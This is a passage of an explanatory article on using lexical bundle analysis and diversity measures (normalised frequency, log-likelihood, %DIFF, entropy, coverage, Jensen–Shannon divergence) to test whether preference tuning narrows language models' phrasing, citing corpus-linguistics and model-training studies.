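# Using lexical bundle analysis to measure how preference tuning narrows model language

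## What are lexical bundles, and why look for them in the output of tuned models?

A lexical bundle is a sequence of three or more words that occurs often and in many different texts, regardless of its meaning or grammatical structure. Examples include "on the other hand", but also "I don't know what" and "at the end of", which aren't idioms. The term comes from corpus linguistics, which studies language by counting features of large collections of real text (corpora). Linguists mostly use bundles to describe how one kind of speech or writing differs from another. Bundles have lately attracted interest for another reason, which is that chatbots often repeat certain phrases, and many people suspect that the later stages of training are the cause.

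### Bundles and registers

*A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English* (Biber, 2009) reports that "on the other hand" occurs 550 times in 5.3 million words of academic prose, or about once every ten thousand words. "At the same time" occurs 377 times and "it is possible to" 335 times. Only 15% of the lexical bundles in conversation and fewer than 5% of those in academic prose form a complete phrase or clause. The rest end where the new information would start, as in "the nature of the" or "I want you to". Biber treats bundles as frames for discourse that express an attitude or link to what came before, while the words after them supply the content.

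A phrase frame is a recurrent sequence of words with an open slot. "It is important to" shares a frame with "it is necessary to" and "it is possible to". In Biber's academic corpus, "necessary" fills the slot 10% of the time and "possible" 16%. "On the other hand" is much more fixed, with "on the" coming before "other hand" 97% of the time. Frames matter for chatbots because one of the wordings that readers complain about most, "not X but Y", is a frame whose fixed words are never adjacent, so a count of unbroken sequences would miss it.

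Bundles vary a great deal between registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation of use, such as news reports, fiction or conversation. Of the 44 most common four-word bundles in conversation, Biber found that 41 were pieces of clauses, like "I don't know why". In academic prose, 14 of the 19 most common were pieces of noun or prepositional phrases, like "as a result of". Written registers also differ from one another. Biber and Barbieri (2007), in *Lexical bundles in university spoken and written registers*, compared lectures, office hours, study groups, textbooks, syllabi and other kinds of university language. Bundles were very common in written course material such as syllabi and far rarer in textbooks, and each register had its own set. English therefore has no single normal amount of stock wording, and a model's prose can be called formulaic only in comparison with a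 particular register.

Linguists were counting recurrent word combinations before the term "lexical bundle" first appeared in the *Longman Grammar of Spoken and Written English* (1999). In that book, Douglas Biber and his collaborators replicated a method that Bengt Altenberg had used in 1993. Cortes, in *Situating lexical bundles in the formulaic language spectrum*, traces the whole line of research to their decision to do so. The method is attractive because it assumes so little. According to Biber, this kind of analysis in its most basic form assumes only that words exist. A program counts every sequence of a chosen length and keeps those that pass one threshold for frequency and another for spread across texts. Both thresholds are conventions, and researchers set them differently.

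### Counting without a theory of memory

Lexical bundles are identified by frequency, whereas a formulaic sequence is defined by how a speaker stores it. The linguist Alison Wray defined a formulaic sequence in 2002 as a string that is or appears to be prefabricated, "stored and retrieved whole from memory at the time of use". *Formulaic Sequence (FS) Cannot Be an Umbrella Term in SLA* (Myles and Cordier, 2016) calls this the most widely used definition of its kind and shows that a phrase can be common in a language without being stored whole by a particular speaker. Its example is a learner of English who says "you know what I mean" haltingly, with a word missing. The phrase is a formula of English, but this learner is assembling it on the spot. Myles and Cordier also describe a dictation experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which even native speakers did not reproduce every frequent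 cluster in a way that suggested they had stored it whole.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Idioms like "lock, stock and barrel" are rare, yet people process them quickly. People also process frequent, transparent strings like "in the middle of the" faster than similar strings like "in the front of the". Wray (2012), in *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language?*, concludes that neither frequency nor opacity of meaning alone can explain both results, and she doubts that researchers on formulaic language are all studying one phenomenon. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Wray has elsewhere applied "formulaic sequence" to any string there is some reason to treat as a unit, and Biber and Barbieri take high frequency to reflect prefabricated status. The narrow 2002 sense is useful here because it separates claims about the mind from frequency counts.

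Only the count can be applied to a language model without further assumptions. Tests of whether a phrase is stored whole rely on hesitation, reaction time and eye movement, which a model doesn't have. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so it produces "on the other hand" step by step, like any other text. The network might still treat the phrase as a unit internally, and *Everyone Was Right* (2026) argues that lexical representations in language models are both abstract and holistic. A bundle analyst can leave that question open, because a bundle count describes a body of text, whoever or whatever wrote it. However, the count alone does not explain why a sequence is frequent.

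### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

To make an assistant, developers start with a base model, a network they have trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. People write some of these examples, and other models write many of the rest. If an older assistant used an expression often, a new model trained on its responses can pick it up even if no one preferred it.

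After SFT, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt with the better one marked. The judge may be a person or another language model. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) note in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that among open datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture rely on GPT-4-class judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 rely on human raters. So the "human feedback" in the usual name for this training sometimes comes from a model.

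Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of two common ways to use the pairs. It first uses them to train a separate reward model, which learns to give any response a score. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also includes in its outline of RLHF a penalty that keeps the assistant close to a reference model, typically its own earlier SFT version.

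Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, stresses that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It still uses a reference model, but only as a baseline. Anyone trying to explain the recurring phrases of a DPO-tuned chatbot therefore has to look to the preference pairs, because there is no separate reward model to examine. "Preference tuning" covers both DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

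Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example whether a number is right or whether code passes its tests. Nobody judges the prose, but the wording can still change because some ways of writing out a solution lead to correct answers more often than others.

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model family, with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and released a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each stage. Outsiders can compare these checkpoints to study what each stage changed, which they can't do with commercial assistants released only in finished form.

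### The question

Suppose preference tuning moves probability onto a few ways of opening an answer, hedging a claim, drawing a contrast and wrapping up. The same word sequences should then recur in answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about the tides. Bundle analysis should be able to detect this repetition. The questions are whether it does, how large the effect is, and what we can learn from an overused phrase about the preferences behind it.

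There are decent grounds for expecting preference tuning to narrow a model's language. Slocum and colleagues consider a rater who hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence uses. Ideally the model would keep using both, but under the usual form of RLHF or DPO, the best-scoring policy almost always picks the same one. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a rater comparing two single responses can reward "rather than" or a similar contrast for reading well there, but can't register the harm of repeating it across a text. The argument seems to apply even more strongly across conversations, because the rater never sees the many other answers that open the same way.

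Bundle analysis measures across-prompt recurrence, which is how often the same wording appears in answers to different prompts. Most research on lost variety instead measures within-prompt diversity, the degree to which repeated answers to one prompt differ. For example, when Slocum and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the doctor was often Dr. Amelia. A model could write about Dr. Amelia every time without using any phrase from that story in its explanation of the tides. It could also give twenty quite different answers to each prompt and begin nearly all of them with the same four words.

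Some lexical bundles recur across topics in human writing too. Reppen, in *Lexical bundles across disciplines*, examined more than 700 four-word bundles from introductory courses in nine disciplines. Those that appeared in at least four disciplines typically guided the reader through the text, while those confined to one or two often carried subject matter. A chatbot that uses guiding phrases is therefore doing what textbooks do, so the useful measure is how much more it repeats them across topics than human writers do.

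People often state the link to preference tuning with more confidence than the evidence allows. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" figure, names RLHF as probably the decisive source of its overuse, but concedes that this is an inference because the paper compares human text only with tuned models, not base models. A direct test would give the same prompts to a base model and to each later checkpoint of that model. It would extract every bundle at each stage, count how many prompts produce each one, and compare the results with human text in the same register.

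Some studies have carried out parts of that test. The broadest is a 2026 industry study by Druck and colleagues, which Zamaraeva and colleagues summarise. It compared 90,000 articles by nine recent models with 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT, and found thousands of words and phrases characteristic of particular models. All nine models were finished products, so the study can't compare stages of training.

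*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) does include base models. In its English corpus of model text, "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words, but it never occurs in the human reference corpus. The phrase is rare or absent in base models and common in tuned models from different companies. The paper suggests that models picked it up by learning from text that other models wrote, as described above. If so, the phrase could have entered during SFT, and comparing base models with finished ones cannot rule that out.

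Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, come closest to the full design, though for only one phrase frame. They counted the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" in answers to 1,061 prompts from twelve checkpoints in five model families. The frame was denser after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and denser again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO checkpoint. As they note, these comparisons are observational, and most checkpoints still used the frame less often than it appears in the human reference. Zamaraeva and colleagues set up a similar series in English, with "rather than" and Tülu 3 8B, but theirs begins after SFT and so has no base model. Both teams chose their construction because readers had already noticed it, whereas a bundle analysis would also find constructions that nobody has noticed.

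Other work suggests that preference tuning may not be the only cause of narrower language. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to imitate human comments on student essays. It was trained on no preference pairs, yet it repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the humans did. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, to "pick a word", about 200 times each. The base model never chose "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. One word from one prompt is weak evidence about phrases, but it shows why a study needs the SFT checkpoint as well as the base model. Otherwise, it will attribute changes made by SFT to preference tuning.

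*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did a small phrase count for the reinforcement learning stage, searching solutions to mathematics problems for seven kinds of reasoning phrase, such as "let me check". With a suitable cue in its prompt, the Olmo 3 7B base model produced these phrases at rates broadly similar to those of the model after reinforcement learning. Some of what looks like a product of this training may therefore already be available in the base model with the right prompt.

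Preprints up to late 2026 apparently include no full bundle analysis over successive checkpoints of one model, though a linguistics journal may have published one that machine-learning researchers have not noticed. Such an analysis would face few obstacles, since the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints and the preference data behind them are public.

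## How does a linguist find and classify lexical bundles?

A bundle analysis starts with a program that splits the text into words, whether the text comes from textbooks or model checkpoints. Biber and Barbieri followed ordinary spelling, so "cannot", "don't" and "self-control" each counted as one word. These words aren't the same as a language model's tokens. The program records the first four words, moves forward one word, records the four words that start there, and repeats this to the end of the text. From "the results of the study suggest" it gets "the results of the", "results of the study" and "of the study suggest". Biber and Barbieri dropped any sequence that ran across a punctuation mark or a change of speaker. Chatbot answers often contain headings and bullet points, so an analyst also has to decide whether a line break ends a sequence.

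Most studies of writing use four-word sequences, partly for convenience. According to Hyland (2012), in *Bundles in Academic Discourse*, three-word bundles are extremely common but usually not very interesting, while four-word bundles are over ten times as frequent as five-word ones. A four-word list also usually has about a hundred items, few enough to sort by hand. Chen and Baker (2010), in *Lexical Bundles in L1 and L2 Academic Writing*, a comparison of native and non-native writers of English, suggest that this manageable size is probably why four-word bundles became so popular.

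The researcher then relates each count to the size of the corpus:

normalised frequency = (occurrences ÷ words in the corpus) × 1,000,000

A phrase that occurs three times in 50,400 words of office-hour conversation has a normalised frequency of 60 per million.

### Cut-offs

The *Longman Grammar* set the minimum frequency for a bundle at 10 occurrences per million words, and Hyland used 20 in his studies. Biber, Conrad and Cortes (2004), in *If you look at*, a study of university teaching and textbooks, used 40. Biber and Barbieri also used 40 and call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but it makes a large difference to the number of bundles found. In four million words of academic prose, Bestgen (2019), in *Comparing lexical bundles across corpora of different sizes*, found 121 four-word bundles at a cut-off of 20 per million and 31 at 40.

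A lexical bundle must usually appear in at least three to five texts, or in 10% of the texts in the corpus, to exclude phrases that only one author favors. For chatbot output, it makes sense to count prompts rather than individual answers. If a model uses a phrase in all twenty of its answers to one question, those answers should count as one text, because they don't show whether the model also uses the phrase in answers to other questions.

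### Cleaning the list

The raw list counts some wordings twice. Chen and Baker merged "it has been suggested" and "has been suggested that" because each occurred six times, always as part of the five-word string "it has been suggested that". They also merged "as a result of" (17 occurrences) with "a result of the" (5), because every case of the rarer phrase overlapped with a case of the more common one. *Comparative Analysis of Lexical Bundles in Academic Writings by Native English Speakers* (Aybek and Can, 2025) describes LBiaP, a program that Cortes and Lake introduced in 2023 to detect such overlaps automatically.

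Chen and Baker then removed strings that depended on a topic, such as "the Second World War" or words copied from an essay question. Cleaning reduced the British students' count from 120 bundles to 104 and the published academics' count from 118 to 108, so the academics now had more. Chen and Baker suggest that differences in cleaning may help explain why they found that the number of bundles rises with a writer's proficiency, whereas Hyland found the most bundles in master's theses and the fewest in published articles. Hyland had kept topic-bound strings such as "in the Hong Kong" and had not merged overlapping bundles. Copied wording is a problem with chatbots too, because their answers often repeat part of the question.

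Some researchers also delete sequences that don't look like meaningful units. Aybek and Can, for instance, picked out the meaningful ones by hand. This makes the list more useful to language teachers, but it may remove the unexpected wording that a bundle count is useful for finding.

A researcher can count the different bundles that remain, so that "as a result of" adds one to the total however often it occurs, or count every occurrence. Chen and Baker report both, because a corpus could contain very few different bundles but repeat each one often. If preference tuning concentrates a model's wording on a few phrases, the number of different bundles might fall while the total number of occurrences rises.

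### Grammatical form

Chen and Baker sort bundles by form into three broad groups. Noun-based bundles contain a noun phrase and the start of its modifier, like "the nature of the". Preposition-based bundles start with a preposition, like "as a result of". Verb-based bundles contain a verb, like "it is possible to" or "is based on the". For spoken language, researchers often use the divisions of Biber and colleagues, which separate main-clause fragments ("it's going to be") from dependent-clause fragments ("if you want to").

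### Function

Deciding what a bundle does in a text takes more judgment. Biber and Barbieri listed every occurrence of a bundle with the words around it and looked for what the uses had in common. They then sorted the bundles into the three classes that Biber, Conrad and Cortes had introduced:

- Stance bundles express certainty, desire, obligation, intention or ability, as in "I don't know what", "it is important to" and "to be able to".
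- Discourse organisers introduce a topic or link it to what came before, as in "if you look at" and "on the other hand".
- Referential bundles pick out a thing, a quantity, a time, a place or some attribute, as in "at the end of", "in the case of" and "or something like that".

These are the results for Chen and Baker's three groups of writers, as percentages of the different bundles each group used. A few bundles fit none of the grammatical groups.

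| | Published academics | British students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun-based | 32.5 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| Preposition-based | 36.0 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| Verb-based | 28.9 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Referential | 60 | 37 | 41 |
| Discourse-organising | 21 | 39 | 42 |
| Stance | 19 | 24 | 16 |

The two student groups resemble each other more than either resembles the academics, though some of this may be due to the difference between assignments and published articles rather than a difference in skill.

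In 2008, Ken Hyland devised another scheme for research writing. Research-oriented bundles describe the writer's activities and the world ("at the beginning of", "in the present study"). Text-oriented bundles organise the argument ("on the other hand", "in the next section"). Participant-oriented bundles concern the writer or reader ("it is possible that", "should be noted that"). In research articles, 60% of the bundles were text-oriented, 26% research-oriented and 14% participant-oriented. In master's theses, research-oriented bundles were the largest group, at 49%.

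The two schemes look similar but classify some bundles differently. Biber classes "in the case of" as referential because it specifies a condition, while Hyland classes it as text-oriented because it limits a claim. Published academic writing can therefore be 60% referential in one study and 60% text-oriented in another without any conflict. Biber, Conrad and Cortes classed bundles like "that's one of the" as referential, but Biber and Barbieri later moved them to the discourse organisers because speakers often use them to sum up a main point. A study of chatbots that reports "more stance bundles" therefore has to name the scheme it used, and ideally a second person should sort the same list independently.

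### Phrase frames

A count of unbroken sequences treats "in the absence of" and "in the presence of" as unrelated. A program can find the frame they share, "in the * of", by replacing one word of each sequence with a blank, at each position in turn, and adding up the sequences that then match. Hyland points out that ordinary bundle software finds "the relationship between the" but misses the same pattern in "the clear relationship between the". "Not X but Y" is even harder to find, because X may be one word or ten. The analyst has to write a search pattern for it, and therefore needs to know the frame beforehand.

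Once a program has found a frame, the interesting question is how freely the slot varies. In Chen and Baker's corpora, these words filled the slot in "in the * of":

| | Occurrences | Different fillers | Commonest filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published academics | 87 | 10 | "case" and "context", 22% each |
| British students | 35 | 3 | "case", 66% |
| Chinese students | 19 | 3 | "case", 53% |

The simplest measure of variability divides the number of different fillers by the number of occurrences. This ratio tends to fall as occurrences accumulate, so it is misleading when one group uses the frame much more often than another. The ratio is 0.16 for the Chinese students, 0.11 for the academics and 0.09 for the British students. The Chinese students have the highest ratio even though they used only three different words in the slot, because the academics used the frame more than four times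 as often as the Chinese students.

Entropy avoids some of this trouble by taking into account how evenly the fillers share the slot. If *p* is the share of occurrences that a given filler accounts for, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the fillers. A slot that always holds the same word has an entropy of zero. For "in the * of" the value is 3.1 bits for the academics, 1.2 for the British students and 1.5 for the Chinese students. This corresponds to about eight or nine equally common fillers for the academics and between two and three for either group of students. Entropy still depends somewhat on sample size, since a small sample misses rare fillers. All these figures also leave out any filler that occurred fewer than four times, because Chen and Baker built the frames from bundles that had already passed their cut-off. A study of slot variability should count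 the fillers before it applies a cut-off to them.

### Comparing one phrase across two corpora

To find out which phrases one corpus overuses, researchers run a keyness analysis, which compares the frequency of each item in a study corpus with its frequency in a reference corpus. Most of them use log-likelihood. Suppose a phrase occurs O₁ times in a study corpus of N₁ words and O₂ times in a reference corpus of N₂ words. If both corpora used it at the same rate, the expected counts would be

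E₁ = N₁ × (O₁ + O₂) ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

E₂ = N₂ × (O₁ + O₂) ÷ (N₁ + N₂)

and the log-likelihood is

LL = 2 × [O₁ ln(O₁ ÷ E₁) + O₂ ln(O₂ ÷ E₂)]

The full version adds two more terms for all the words outside the phrase, but they make almost no difference for a rare phrase. "In the context of" occurs 19 times in Chen and Baker's 164,742 words of published prose and 5 times in their 146,872 words by Chinese students. The expected counts are 12.7 and 11.3, and LL is 7.2. An LL above 6.63 corresponds to *p* < 0.01, meaning a gap this large would arise less than one time in a hundred if the two groups used the phrase equally often.

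Log-likelihood measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, which isn't the same as how large the difference is. If both corpora were ten times as big and the rates stayed the same, LL would rise from 7.2 to 72. Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, therefore proposed a measure of size, %DIFF. With NF for normalised frequency, it is

%DIFF = (NF in study corpus − NF in reference corpus) ÷ NF in reference corpus × 100

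For "in the context of", the two rates are 115 and 34 per million, so %DIFF is 239. The academics used the phrase about 3.4 times as often.

The choice of measure matters greatly in large corpora. Gabrielatos and Marchi compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 and 2005, about 250 million words in total, and ranked the words by log-likelihood and by %DIFF, the percentage difference in frequency. Only three words appeared in both top-100 lists. "The" ranked second by log-likelihood, with a score above 32,000, but its frequency differed by only 9.7%. They recommend ranking by %DIFF and including only statistically significant differences.

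%DIFF can't be calculated directly for phrases that never occur in the reference corpus, because that would mean dividing by zero. Gabrielatos and Marchi replace the zero with a tiny number, 10⁻¹⁹. For "a testament to the", with 163 occurrences per million words of model text and none in the human corpus, this would give a %DIFF of about 1.6 × 10²³, which shows only that the phrase was absent from the human corpus. It would be clearer to list such phrases separately with their raw counts and the size of the reference corpus, because a phrase missing from one million words may well appear in a hundred million.

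Neither measure takes dispersion into account. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, used log-likelihood to find the words most typical of academic writing in the Brown corpus, a one-million-word sample of American English. The top 50 included "staining" and "bronchial", which occur 37 and 29 times but each in only one file. He proposes scoring frequency, association with the study corpus and dispersion separately. Egbert and Biber (2019) had suggested a simpler remedy, keeping the log-likelihood formula but entering the number of texts that contain an item instead of its number of occurrences. This suits chatbot output well because the result depends on how many prompts draw out a phrase, and an answer that repeats it ten times counts only once.

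### How corpus size and text length change the result

Researchers can fairly safely compare one phrase across corpora of different sizes, but not the number of bundles, partly because a normalised cut-off has to be rounded to a whole number of occurrences. In a corpus of 78,060 words, a cut-off of 20 per million comes to 1.6 occurrences. Rounding up to 2 makes the real cut-off 25.6 per million, while rounding down to 1 would let in every sequence in the corpus. A cut-off of 40 per million comes to 3.1 occurrences, which can be rounded to 3 (38.4 per million) or 4 (51.2 per million). If the researcher also requires a bundle to appear in three different texts, it has to occur at least three times anyway. The cut-off of 20 and the rounded-down cut-off of 40 then produce the same list, because this dispersion rule excludes any sequence that occurs only twice. Chen and Baker recommend reporting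 the raw cut-off as well as the normalised one.

Corpus size also affects the number of bundles found, even with careful rounding. Bestgen drew 100,000 random samples of each of several sizes from five corpora and found that more bundles passed the same normalised cut-off in smaller samples. With a cut-off of 20 occurrences per million words and a minimum of three texts, FLOB, a one-million-word corpus of British writing, contained 53 four-word bundles, while 150,000-word samples from it contained 130 on average.

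Comparing corpora of different sizes can reverse a finding. FLOB has 743 three-word bundles and FROWN, its American counterpart, has 570, so British writing appears slightly more formulaic. But a 150,000-word sample of FROWN has 1,073 on average, so a researcher who compared that sample with the whole of FLOB would conclude that American writing is more formulaic.

Bestgen traces the effect to Zipf's law, under which a few words and sequences are very common and many are rare. In 150,000 words, a sequence needs only three occurrences to reach the threshold of 20 per million. Thousands of sequences have a true rate below that, and some of them will occur three times by chance. Far fewer sequences have a true rate above the threshold and miss it by chance, so the list grows. A researcher who compares a small sample of chatbot output with a large human corpus may therefore conclude that the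 chatbot uses more bundles even if it doesn't.

Biber and Barbieri seem to have found the opposite. They found 37 bundles in 50,000 words of classroom teaching, 45 in 200,000 words, and 84 in the full 1.25 million words. The number of texts probably explains this. Their class sessions average about 7,100 words, so 50,000 words hold only about seven sessions, and a bundle had to appear in three of them. In the full corpus, it had to appear in only five of 176. Bestgen's 150,000-word samples of FLOB each contained about 75 short extracts, so bundles could easily meet a three-text minimum.

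The number and length of the texts affect comparisons of bundle use, as does the total number of words. Two sets of research articles that match in discipline, date and audience can still appear to differ in bundle use because one set contains more texts or longer ones. Pan, in *Methodological differences matter*, applied different cut-offs to the same pair of corpora and got conflicting results. Pan found that even a proportional dispersion rule, such as requiring a bundle to appear in 10% of the texts, favours the corpus with fewer texts.

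The simplest remedy, and the one Bestgen most recommends, is to make the corpora the same size. If one corpus is much larger, a researcher can draw many random samples from it and average the results, or take an extract from each text so that the number of texts stays the same. Bestgen also found that the problem becomes minor once every corpus has at least a million words. These conditions are easier to meet with chatbots than with student essays, because a researcher can generate more answers. Answer length is harder to control, since one model may write three times as much as another to the same prompt.

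### How much human registers differ

Human registers differ widely in their number of bundles, even when the corpora are the same size. Bestgen compared four million words of conversation with four million words of academic prose, each from 142 texts. With a cutoff of 20 occurrences per million words, conversation had 434 four-word bundles and academic prose had 121. Part of this gap exists because conversation is repetitive in general. Among written registers, Hyland reports that academic writing has a larger set of common four-word sequences than news or fiction.

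The functions of bundles also vary with the type of speech or text. In Biber and Barbieri's university corpus, stance bundles made up more than 60% of the distinct bundles in office hours, study groups and service encounters (students dealing with staff at a university desk). Classroom teaching was more mixed, with 34 stance bundles, 27 discourse organisers and 23 referential bundles. In brochures, handbooks and catalogues, almost 70% of the bundles were referential, many of them names of offices or colleges. Syllabi and assignments are also written texts, but more than half of their bundles expressed stance. Some of these subcorpora had only about 50,000 words, so the broad proportions are more reliable than the results for any individual bundle.

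The wording of common bundles can be specific to a register. Hyland lists "he shook his head" and "the edge of the" as common in fiction, and "for the first time" and "a spokesman for the" as common in news. Bundles also vary within academic writing. Electrical engineers used 213 different four-word bundles, while biologists used 131. Only four bundles were among the 30 most common in each of four disciplines: "on the other hand", "at the same time", "in the case of" and "as well as the".

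Service encounters were the one university register where Biber and Barbieri often found long, complete formulas. Staff at the student business office told one student after another, with small variations, "it's going to take just a minute for that to go through", then "go ahead and sign that for me", then "have a good day". Their wording probably became so fixed because they carried out the same few transactions all day. A chatbot may also answer thousands of similar requests, so some repetition across its answers would be unsurprising even without preference tuning.

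## How can a narrowing of language be turned into a number?

Some repetition is normal in every register, so a claim that tuning narrows a model's language should be backed by a number. The right number depends on which of three changes "narrow" refers to, and each can happen without the others. The model may use a phrase more often than it appears in a reference corpus, which is a shift in the average. Its answers may differ less from one another, which is a smaller spread around the average. Or it may say the same kind of thing in fewer ways, which is a concentration on a few forms.

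### Shift, spread and concentration

The simplest measure of a shift is the ratio of two normalised frequencies:

ratio = NF in the model's text ÷ NF in the baseline

This ratio carries the same information as %DIFF. It measures how far the model is from human usage if the baseline is human writing, or what training changed if the baseline is the base model. A high ratio for one phrase isn't by itself evidence of narrowing, because the model may have added that phrase without dropping any others.

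For spread, a researcher can calculate the rate *x* of a feature in each text and take the variance across *n* texts:

s² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose four people each write an essay and use "not X but Y" 0, 0, 0 and 4 times, while a model writes four essays and uses it once in each. Both average one use per essay, but the variance is 4 for the people and 0 for the model. A reader would notice nothing odd in any single essay by the model.

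The average and the spread can also suggest opposite conclusions. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one exam question to 240 people and to four ChatGPT models, which wrote 30 essays each. They counted the different words in every stretch of fifty words. The eight groups of people averaged 38.3 to 38.7, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.1. The models averaged 41.3 to 45.0, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8. So the models used a more varied vocabulary than the people did, but the amount of variety differed much less from essay to essay. Part of the difference in spread must come from the design, since each human group consisted of thirty different people, while each model wrote all thirty of its essays. One person writing thirty essays on the same question would probably vary less too.

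Variances of phrase counts are hard to compare because variance tends to rise with the average. A model that uses a phrase five times as often as people do may therefore have a larger variance even if its answers are more uniform. Dividing the variance by the average partly corrects for this.

Concentration calls for entropy, which works for any set of alternatives as well as for the fillers of a slot. Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 answers by the phrase frame that opens them. If eight frames occur equally often, the entropy is 3 bits. If one frame takes 70% of the answers and three others take 10% each, it is

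H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

Bits are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into an effective number of types:

effective number = 2ᴴ

This gives an effective number of 8 for the even distribution and about 2.6 for the uneven one. The idea comes from ecology, where a community with an effective number of *h* is as diverse as one with *h* equally common species (*Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, 2025). The model with the favourite opening has four frames, but it is only as varied as a model that uses two or three equally often.

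Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that effective numbers can be compared as ratios and percentages. A model that drops four of eight equally common frames has lost half its variety, and its effective number also halves, from 8 to 4. Its entropy falls by only a third, from 3 bits to 2, so reporting "33% less entropy" would understate the loss.

An effective number can be calculated with different formulas. The inverse Simpson index, 1 ÷ Σ *p*², gives more weight to common types than the entropy formula does, and puts the uneven distribution at 1.9 instead of 2.6. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of 73 websites that people built with AI, reports 8.0 distinct designs by the entropy formula and 6.0 by inverse Simpson for the same grouping of sites. Researchers therefore have to name the formula they used, and can't compare their result with one from a different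 formula.

### Bundle coverage

Bundle coverage is the share of running words that fall inside at least one bundle:

coverage = words inside a bundle ÷ all words × 100

Each word counts once, even if it belongs to several bundles. "At the end of the day" contains three four-word sequences, and if all three are bundles, they cover six words, not twelve.

Vilkaitė (2016), in *Formulaic language is not all the same*, calculated coverage for four registers of British English, using about a million words of each. Bundles of three to nine words covered 13.8% of newspaper text, 19.3% of academic prose, 25.8% of fiction and 58.3% of conversation. The *Longman Grammar* had reported a similar figure for academic prose, about 21%, but only about 30% for conversation. Vilkaitė treated contractions like "don't" as two words, but estimates that this explains only about six percentage points of the gap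 and suspects that the two collections of conversation differ. Someone studying a chatbot should therefore run the same program on both the human and the chatbot texts rather than take a human baseline from a published table. The two sets should also be the same size, because the excess of bundles that Bestgen found in small corpora would also inflate coverage.

The source of the bundle list also determines what coverage measures. Coverage shows how much the model repeats itself if the list is extracted from the model's own output, and how much it uses human stock phrases if the list comes from human writing. A model that had replaced phrases like "on the other hand" with its own stock phrases would score high with the first list and low with the second.

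Coverage leaves out phrase frames, which affects some registers more than others. Biber found that the typical patterns of conversation are fixed sequences, while those of academic writing are mostly frames of function words around a slot for a content word. Vilkaitė suspects that newspapers score low on coverage for the same reason. In *Lexical frames in academic prose and conversation*, Gray and Biber tried to extract the full set of frames directly from a corpus, because most earlier studies had started from a few frames chosen by intuition or from frequent unbroken sequences.

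Coverage also does not measure concentration, since either five bundles or five hundred could cover 20% of a model's words. It is best to report coverage together with the effective number of bundles, calculated with *p* as each bundle's share of all bundle occurrences.

### Divergence between two sets of bundles

To compare whole sets of bundles, a researcher can list every bundle found in either corpus and calculate each one's share, *p* in the human text and *q* in the model's text. A common measure of the difference between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

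KL(P‖Q) = Σ *p* log₂ (*p* ÷ *q*)

RLHF uses the same quantity, calculated over whole answers, as its penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. For bundles it has a serious drawback, which is that it becomes infinite as soon as one human bundle is missing from the model's text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

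JSD runs from 0, when the bundle shares are identical, to 1 bit, when the corpora have no bundle in common. In the earlier example of opening frames, if the four frames of the uneven distribution are among the original eight, KL(P‖Q) is infinite because four frames have disappeared, while JSD is about 0.41 bits.

A large divergence does not imply narrowing. If a model replaced its eight equally common openings with eight new ones, also equally common, JSD would reach its maximum but the effective number would still be 8. Narrowing can also leave JSD at zero. If a model used every bundle exactly twice as often as people do, each bundle's share would be the same as in human text. Two samples from the same source also diverge a little by chance, so it makes sense to split the human corpus at random first and measure the JSD between the halves.

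### Two ways to be repetitive

All these measures need a decision about which answers to pool. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, draw the distinction with two formulas that work for any diversity measure D:

within-prompt diversity = the average, over all prompts, of D(all answers to that prompt)

across-prompt diversity = D(one answer from each prompt)

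One study sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Its measure of across-prompt diversity is not quite the opposite of across-prompt recurrence, because it also rises when the prompts are about different subjects.

Two invented models show how much these measures can differ. Each answers 100 prompts 16 times, in exactly 100 words. The fixed-answer model repeats its answer to a given prompt word for word, but its answers to different prompts share no four-word sequence. The fixed-frame model opens every answer with "the key thing to remember is that" but never repeats any other four-word sequence.

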